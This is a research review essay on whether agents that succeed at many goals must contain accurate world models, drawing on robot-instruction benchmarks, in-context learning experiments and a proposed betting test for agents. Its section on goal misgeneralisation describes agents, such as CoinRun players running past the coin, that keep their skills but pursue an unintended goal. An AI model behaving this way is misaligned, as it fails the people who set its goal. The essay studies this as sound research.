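Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, describe two shortcuts, in which either the familiar scene or the wording of the instruction sends a robot to a place it learned in training. When they kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, three of six models went where the original task would have taken them. The other three, π0, π0-FAST and in most attempts π0.5, responded to the new instruction but went to where the requested object had been during training. For these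 models, the instruction changes the behaviour, but it works like the name of a memorised movement.

In π0.5, the network contained information about the object's real position. When Zhang and colleagues moved the object, the model's attention to the object's name followed it to the new place. The instruction affects the movement by two routes, one through the image and one direct. When they blocked the image route, the number of times the robot reached the moved object fell from 29 in 200 to 0. When they blocked the direct route instead, it rose to 64. A method that strengthens the image route and suppresses the direct one raised success on relocated objects from 16.6% to 40.8% without further training.

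The procedure of Richens and colleagues uses only the agent's policy, so it would miss information that the network holds but doesn't act on. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports a similar gap and finds the same failures in world-action models, which learn to predict future images as well as movements. Learning to predict the environment doesn't guarantee that an agent will pursue the goal it receives.

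### When the scene already determines the goal

The training data explains these failures. If a scene with salad dressing and a basket always comes with the same instruction, a policy that ignores the instruction fits the data as well as one that follows it. Adding more scenes, each with its own instruction, increases the number of trained goals, but a policy can still fit the data while ignoring the instructions.

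Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure this with scene entropy, the average uncertainty about which task a demonstration shows once the starting scene is known. With equal numbers of demonstrations for each task, it is

Σ (K_s / K) log₂ K_s,

where K_s is the number of tasks that share scene s, and K is the total number of tasks. LIBERO's scene entropy is 0.880 bits, equivalent to choosing among 1.8 equally likely tasks. Most of this comes from one of its four suites, LIBERO-Goal, in which ten tasks share a scene. These ten tasks out of 40 contribute 0.25 × log₂ 10, or 0.83 bits. Most of the others have a scene to themselves.

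If the explanation is right, removing the instruction should lower success rates the most in LIBERO-Goal. Fang and colleagues tested three models this way, and the table gives the results.

| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Present | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0 | Present | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% |
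| π0 | Removed | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |
| π0.5 | Present | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| π0.5 | Removed | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |

Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 succeed on LIBERO-Goal about one time in ten, the rate expected from picking one of the ten tasks at random. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) found the same pattern in another model and concludes that robots need language only when the scene leaves the goal open. However, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also tested OpenVLA-OFT without instructions and reported a significant drop only in the Long suite. It agrees with the other studies that the model often ignores its instructions.

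This matters for the theorem because the extraction procedure holds the state fixed and changes only the goal. Suppose a robot does the same thing whatever the instruction, and an observer offers it the bets on the booking service. The observer will estimate the chance that a request goes through as about zero if the robot always presses A, and about one if it always presses B, regardless of how reliable the service is.

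*ReSteer* (2026) uses conditional mutual information to measure how much the instruction affects the robot's next action in a given state. The measure is close to zero for a robot that ignores language. A robot can score high without following the instruction, because its behaviour may change with the wording and still be wrong.

#### Scenes with many goals

Each of RoboFollow's training scenes supports 4 to 16 tasks. There are 75 tasks in total, and the scene entropy is 3.78 bits. Guo and colleagues trained nine models on 3,750 demonstrations from these scenes and tested them on the trained tasks and on three variations. The table gives the intent score, which measures whether the robot attempts the instructed task, for tasks about spatial relations such as "to the left of".

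| Model | Trained tasks | Objects swapped | Familiar words recombined | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.1% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 44.9% |
| π0.5, no instruction | 16.0% | 0.5% | 16.6% | 17.4% |
| π0 | 98.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% | 15.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 9.8% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.6% |

The first column shows that π0.5 uses the instruction when the scene alone isn't enough to identify the task, but the other columns show that it doesn't reliably follow new instructions. Guo and colleagues suggest that the models treat instructions as labels for tasks. Seventy-five labels would be enough to get every trained task right. OpenVLA-OFT shows that an agent can also train on goals without mastering them.

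Doubling the demonstrations for each task from 25 to 50 didn't close the gap. In a set of 16 tasks, it raised π0.5's scores on trained and recombined instructions by about the same amount, leaving them about 55 points apart. Better scene understanding didn't help either. One vision-language model answered 19 of 20 questions about the scene correctly, but a robot built on it scored 6.3% when the objects changed places.

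Guo and colleagues trained every model on their own small dataset and didn't test more varied layouts. They say that broader data might help.

### Robots and agents that follow new instructions

Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0 and π0.5, reports better results with broader data in *π0.7* (2026). Besides the name of the task, the prompts in its training data contain detailed descriptions, generated images of intermediate steps and information about each recording. The model follows varied instructions in unfamiliar environments, including multi-step kitchen tasks. It can also fold laundry with a robot for which it had seen no examples of that task. These are the company's own evaluations, but they are evidence against the view that robots of this kind can only repeat the tasks they trained on.

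Language-model agents also differ from the LIBERO robots more than the benchmark results might suggest. People routinely ask them to carry out long tasks in unfamiliar code or on unfamiliar websites, often with only a single prompt. These agents have mastered many goals that were not in their training data.

This success weakens the argument that narrow training implies narrow mastery, but it doesn't establish the theorem's premise. An agent that folds laundry or repairs a program in a new setting must know which actions tend to work. It can often recover from a bad choice by looking at the result and trying something else, which makes it more useful but also makes its first choice less informative about the odds. A high success rate on long tasks is therefore little direct evidence of whether the agent could win the bets in the proof, even if it could.

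### States, transitions and the best possible score

Applying the theorem to a language-model agent also requires defining things, such as the state, that are easy to define for an agent in a corridor. The state could be the whole transcript of what the agent has seen and done, which works well for prediction. *From Word to World* (2025) trained language models to predict the next state of text environments over many turns, and found that they could keep track of an environment for a long time if the training covered enough kinds of behaviour.

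If the state is the whole transcript, no state ever occurs twice, because a transcript only grows. The agent couldn't return to the start page and send a request 20 times from the same state. The environment would not be communicating, so Theorem 1 would not apply. The tester needs a coarser definition of state, such as "logged in and on the start page".

A coarser state can leave out something that affects the outcome. Suppose the booking service is down all day on 70% of days and works perfectly on the rest. On average, 30% of requests still go through, but on any one day either all 20 succeed or none do. The chance of at most k successes is 0.7 for every k from 0 to 19, so a perfect agent that doesn't know whether the service is down always presses A. An observer who assumed that requests succeed or fail independently would estimate the chance of success as zero. If the state included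 whether the service was down, the chance of success would be 0 or 1, depending on the day. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state, but his version still needs defined hidden states and fixed probabilities of moving between them.

The transition function also depends on what counts as an action. An agent could write a short program that sends all 20 requests instead of sending them one at a time, and a goal of depth 41 would then take only a few steps. Theorem 1 also assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same, but websites change.

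Finally, the failure rate compares an agent's chance of success with the best achievable chance, which few agent benchmarks report. If an agent completes 40% of its tasks, its average failure rate would be 0.6 if a perfect agent could complete all of them, and 0 if no agent could do better than 40% on any of them. The best achievable rate is often close to 100% in simulated robot tasks, but nobody knows it for a request such as "find me a cheaper supplier".

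#### Estimating probabilities and choosing actions

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have recovered transition probabilities from a language-model agent's choices among varied goals. Lu and colleagues tested planners in small simulated environments, not language models.

The closest experiment with a language model is in *Bellman Language Models* (2026). It uses a simulated coding task with 46 states and some hidden variables, for which a program can calculate the expected time any strategy takes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 read a one-page description of the task and estimated the probability of each outcome of each move. A standard planning algorithm then used these estimates to choose a move for every state. This strategy took an average of 29.94 minutes per task, the same as one based on the true probabilities.

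The model did worse when it chose the moves itself. Choosing quickly, it took 32.96 minutes per task and agreed with the strategy based on the true probabilities in 54% of states. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, reasoned about each choice and took 32.21 minutes, agreeing in 59% of states. Both models' descriptions were good enough for near-optimal planning, but their choices didn't make full use of them. An observer who inferred the probabilities from those choices might therefore underestimate how well the models could state them.

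The experiment also shows why the best possible score is hard to define. A strategy with access to the hidden variables would take 18.82 minutes. The quick choices take 10% longer than the planned strategy but 75% longer than the strategy with that access.

The two planned strategies took equally long, but this doesn't show that the model's estimates were accurate. The task's only objective was to minimise time, and different probabilities can lead to equally good plans for a single objective. Testing the estimates through behaviour would require many objectives in the same 46 states, chosen so that the best move depends on the probabilities. The estimates may also have been more accurate than they would be in a real environment, because Claude wrote the simulated world and its probabilities.

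## Whether agents trained on few kinds of goals can succeed at many

Few of the goals that agents train on act as bets on transition probabilities. This does not refute the premise of Theorem 1, because Richens and colleagues define their agents only by a limit on the failure rate and assume nothing about how the agents became competent. A robot that had practised only reaching positions would meet the premise if it could also win bets on how often the action Right works.

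### What competence implies and what it doesn't

The argument from competence to a world model starts with the claim that a particular agent has a low failure rate on a family of goals whose bets cover every transition. Theorem 1 then proves that the agent's policy determines the transition probabilities. The agent's training plays no part in this argument, so a critic who points to narrow training must also claim that agents master only the kinds of goals they train on. A defender has to show that the agent would win the bets, and success at ordinary tasks is weak evidence for that, as the room-booking example showed.

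The theorem also implies that an agent without an accurate model must fail some goals in the family, and its error bound shows how badly. Suppose an observer's estimate of a transition probability p, read from the agent's bets on m attempts, is off by ε. Rearranging the bound gives

δ ≥ 1 − p(1 − p) / (mε²).

If Right works 80% of the time and the robot bets as if it worked 60% of the time, its failure rate on some counting goal with 100 attempts must be at least 0.96. The same robot could still reach every position in the corridor as quickly as possible, so its error doesn't affect users who only send it to positions.

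Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to generalise widely in the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of it. This is true of agents that generalise to the bets, but an agent could be useful for many tasks without generalising to them. An agent may also face bets in its environment that nobody designed. Richens and colleagues suggest that an animal that gets only one attempt at a task, because it dies if it fails, would need a world model for the same reason as the agents in their proof.

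An agent with an accurate world model may still plan badly and fail its goals. Finding a model inside an agent also doesn't show that varied goals produced it. The agents in the experiment by Richens and colleagues learned their models from random actions, before anyone gave them a goal, and a language model might learn how often a booking service fails by reading complaints about it.

Richens and colleagues propose that varied training goals could force an agent to learn a model, which could then support success at goals it never trained on. This requires both that training produce the model and that the agent be able to use it. Letcher and colleagues extracted a model from an agent trained on a handful of goals, then trained new policies inside that model. These policies, rather than the agent's own, chose the actions that reached new goals. The result shows that the agent's values contained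 the information needed to reach those goals, but not that the agent could have reached them itself.

### How many tasks it takes to learn a general method

Experiments on in-context learning measure how the number of training tasks affects success at new ones. In-context learning is a trained network's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without changes to its weights. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied it in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. In each example, the output was the sum of eight inputs weighted by those numbers, plus noise. The network saw up to 16 examples and had to predict each output from its inputs and the earlier examples.

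A network can do this in two ways. It can memorise the training tasks, compare the examples with each, and average the tasks that fit. Or it can work out the eight numbers from the examples by ridge regression, a standard statistical method that doesn't require having trained on the task before. Raventós and colleagues varied the number of training tasks while keeping the total at 128 million training sequences.

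With up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like the memorising method, doing as well as possible on its training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it came closer to ridge regression. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training on the same tasks made the network more like a memoriser, while above it more training made the network better at tasks it had never seen. For a smaller network, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

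This is good evidence that a limited training set can produce a general skill. The threshold also rose only moderately with the length of the lists, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 numbers to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. But the training objective didn't require the general method. A network that memorised every training task would have had a lower training loss, even above the threshold, so the generalisation must have come from the way the network learns.

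Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, but the networks also performed worse. In the small network with about 1,000 tasks or fewer, predictions moved towards ridge regression, the general method, early in training and then back towards memorisation. Quadrupling the number of tasks delayed the turning point by a factor of about 1.9. Even in a setting this simple, then, knowing an agent's training goals is not enough to predict whether it will generalise.

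Later work has found the same shift elsewhere. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it consistently across its settings, including one that involves drawing balls from urns. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) compares 10 training prompts with 100 on a ten-dimensional task. Error on new prompts rose during training with 10 prompts and fell steadily with 100. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the shift happens at the same level of diversity whichever tasks the test uses. The shift can also be partial. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), networks trained on many tasks still memorised some of them, though the proportion fell as the number of tasks grew.

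#### More tasks or more varied tasks

In all of these experiments, the tasks had the same form, and Raventós and colleagues drew the new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. An agent that has practised reaching positions would have to generalise further than this to win a bet, because a bet is a different kind of goal.

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varies the number and range of training tasks separately. Its 480 transformers were each trained on between 4 and 2,048 regression tasks, spread over an angle of 15° to 180°. Networks trained on few tasks did badly on all new tasks. Those trained on many similar tasks did well on similar new tasks but badly on distant ones. Only networks trained on many widely spread tasks did well on both. With 2,048 tasks, networks began to succeed on the most distant tasks at a spread of about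 120°, and making them deeper didn't change that angle.

If goals behave like these tasks, giving a robot thousands more target positions would help it reach new positions without teaching it to bet. However, *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) models tasks as combinations of shared and distinct components and proves that diverse training can lead to success on tasks that had zero probability in training. The new tasks must still share structure with the old ones. Experiments with transformers such as GPT-2 support this result. Language models are more likely to succeed this way than the corridor robot, because their training text contains many descriptions of gambling and probability.

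Experiments with agents have used far fewer tasks, and the results are weaker. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares Skipper, an agent that plans through intermediate checkpoints, with a model-free agent on various numbers of training tasks, over 20 runs per setting. Both generalised better as the number of tasks grew, but the model-free agent matched Skipper only when it had a different task in every episode. That many tasks are usually available only in a simulator. *Vintix* (2025) describes a network trained on 87 control tasks and meant to learn new ones by trial and error. It did no better than random on a new bin-picking task and worse than random on one with a kettle, although it improved with practice on some others.

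This fits the findings on instructions, where training on some constraints helped models follow others. But robots with narrow training often repeated familiar tasks. None of these experiments tested agents on bets. They show that agents can master goals they weren't trained on, to an extent that depends on the range of training goals, the network and the length of training.

### Learning the wrong goal

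An agent may keep its skills in a new situation but use them for the wrong purpose, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the corridor robot trains only with its target at position 5. "Reach the target" and "go right" then lead to the same behaviour, so the robot might learn either. If the target moves to position 2 and the robot, starting from 3, still walks to 5, its failure rate on the new goal is 1, even if it knows everything about the corridor.

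*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that agents trained on Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, pursued the wrong goal after slight changes to the games. Procgen's designers had intended the variety of levels to make agents generalise well. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is at the far right of every training level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Making the training levels more diverse reduced the problem, because the agents could then distinguish the reward from features that usually accompany it.

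*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a transition model and a mistaken idea of which outcomes are good. Improving the transition model could make the agent's behavior worse, since it would pursue the wrong outcome more competently. So the knowledge that the theorems are about doesn't determine which goal the agent pursues.

Training on an average score leaves room for this mistake. Suppose 1% of the robot's training corridors have the target at position 2 and the rest have it at 5. A robot that always goes right succeeds 99% of the time but fails every time in the rare corridors. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur in agents that nearly maximise their average score, but not in agents that nearly minimise their largest expected shortfall across environments.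 In grid-world tests, existing methods based on the shortfall were more robust than standard training, although they didn't always find the policy that minimises the largest shortfall. Theorem 1 similarly concerns the worst case, unlike the results about average failure rates.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether an agent's behaviour in new environments can be predicted from its training. It tests agents from each of more than 100 training procedures in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. According to the paper, researchers still know little about how a sequence of training stages, each with its own goal, shapes the final behaviour. Until they can reliably predict behaviour from training, they have to test an agent to find out which goals it has mastered.

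### Predicting well without the underlying law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether learning to predict an environment accurately, rather than to pursue goals in it, gives a network knowledge that it can apply to new tasks. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each recorded as a sequence of positions. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error).

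The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as a simple function of the two masses and the distance between them. For our solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they searched for the equation that best described the network's answers. Five samples gave five different equations, all nonsensical, and three left out the distance. The same search on a comparison model with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities found the correct law every time.

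Part of this failure may come from training data that revealed little about the planets' masses. Doubling a planet's mass doubles the force on it but hardly changes its orbit, so a network can predict orbits without knowing the masses. This is a gap in coverage like the ones in families of goals, but it doesn't explain why the distance disappeared from three equations, since the network predicted positions almost perfectly. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the reason for the failure as unclear and studies, also using planetary motion, how built-in assumptions guide what a transformer learns.

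#### A corridor and a board game

Vafa and colleagues also used a corridor much like the robot's, with two to five positions and moves that never fail. They trained networks to predict the next move in random sequences of left, right and stay. They then gave every position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on a few labelled sequences, and checked how it labelled others. They repeated this with many sets of labels. A network that relies on position should give the same label to sequences that end in the same place, and often different labels to sequences that end in different places. The researchers ran the same test on the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces.

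The table gives both scores for the five-position corridor and for Othello. A score of 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. The untrained networks started from random weights and learned only the labels.

| Network | Corridor, same state | Corridor, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
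| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained to predict | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM, trained to predict | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |

Learning to predict moves helped both networks in the corridor, though the transformer remained far from perfect. In Othello it didn't help the transformer at all. Yet the move to which each network gave the highest probability was legal 100% of the time in the corridor and about 90% of the time in Othello. The corridor figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because staying put is legal everywhere, so a network that always predicted it would also score 100%.

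Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to treat states alike if they allowed the same next moves. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct Othello boards, the boards it produced were often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves, so the network had kept as much of the board as its training task required.

These networks don't pursue goals, so the results don't contradict Theorem 1, but they weaken the idea that an agent built on a good predictor will automatically have a model it can use for unfamiliar goals. The networks that scored better on the labelling tests also did better on three new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces on the board. Knowledge of the state helped with new tasks, but accurate prediction didn't guarantee that the networks had that knowledge.

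### How to check a particular agent

A researcher can't tell from an agent's training history which goals it has mastered, so applying the theorem to the agent requires testing it on bets. The procedure below uses counting goals with 20 attempts and, as an example, ten transitions. Like the certificate of Lu and colleagues, it requires the true probabilities.

1. Choose the transitions that matter, such as a payment step where a mistake is costly. Their probabilities should vary widely. If they were all near one half, an agent that treated every unknown chance as even would pass.
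2. Get the true probabilities from a simulator or from logs, or measure them. For a transition that happens 30% of the time, about 320 trials give an estimate that is usually within 0.05.
3. Offer the agent the bet at every threshold k from 0 to 19, with A as the opening press for "at most k" and B for "more than k". Record only the first press.
4. Repeat each bet with A and B exchanged, so that a habit of pressing A doesn't look like a belief about the odds. Use a new session each time to stop the agent from learning from earlier questions.
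5. Add control bets on an event whose probability appears in the prompt. These show whether the agent understands the format.
6. In separate sessions, ask the agent directly for each probability.

If the agent always answers the same way, a binary search finds its switching point with at most five bets per transition. That makes 50 bets for ten transitions, or 100 with A and B exchanged. An agent that sometimes changes its answer needs a full sweep. With ten sessions for each threshold and each order of the buttons, that is 400 first presses per transition, or 4,000 for all ten, plus 400 for one control event. Nayebi's estimate can then combine the answers from all the thresholds, with a standard error of at most 0.025 if the sessions are independent. Nobody has to carry out the 20 attempts, so testing a language model takes little compute.

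A tolerance of 0.1 allows for rounding and for errors in the measured probabilities. An agent that guessed at random between 0 and 1 would pass on about one transition in five, so a single pass is weak evidence, but ten passes out of ten would be very unlikely by chance.

The direct question matters because what a language model states and what it does can differ. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities models state with the choices they make in decisions that depend on those probabilities. The choices varied systematically, as if the models had degrees of belief, but they didn't always follow from the stated probabilities and the instructions in the prompt. Some models also chose differently when the same decision was framed differently, for example as a bet. Framing had little effect on the strongest models, and their choices were much closer to what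 their stated probabilities implied. Asking both questions in one session would hide any difference, because the agent could make its choice fit the number it had just given.

| Stated probability | Bets | Likely explanation if the agent passes the control bets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | The policy encodes the probability, and the agent can report it |
| Correct | Wrong | The agent can report the probability but doesn't use it to choose |
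| Wrong | Correct | The policy encodes a probability that the agent doesn't report |
| Wrong | Wrong | There is no sign of the probability in the agent's behaviour |

If the agent fails the control bets, its wrong answers to the other bets are weak evidence about what it knows of the environment. The pattern of wrong answers can also help show whether the agent has misunderstood its goal. If it switches at the right threshold but always bets on the less likely branch, it has the right probability but is pursuing the wrong goal, perhaps because it has misread the rules.

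A pass shows that the agent's policy encodes the probability of that one transition to within about 0.1. It doesn't show that the agent could carry out the attempts or that it uses the probability to plan ordinary tasks. A failure doesn't mean the agent will do badly at those tasks, unless they require it to choose between a risky option and a safe one.

To find out whether training on goals produced the knowledge, the researcher would have to run the same check on a copy of the agent saved before that training. If the earlier copy also passed, the agent had already learned the probability some other way, such as by predicting text. If only the later copy passed, the researcher could find out whether the variety of goals mattered by comparing it with agents that had the same amount of experience but fewer kinds of goals.
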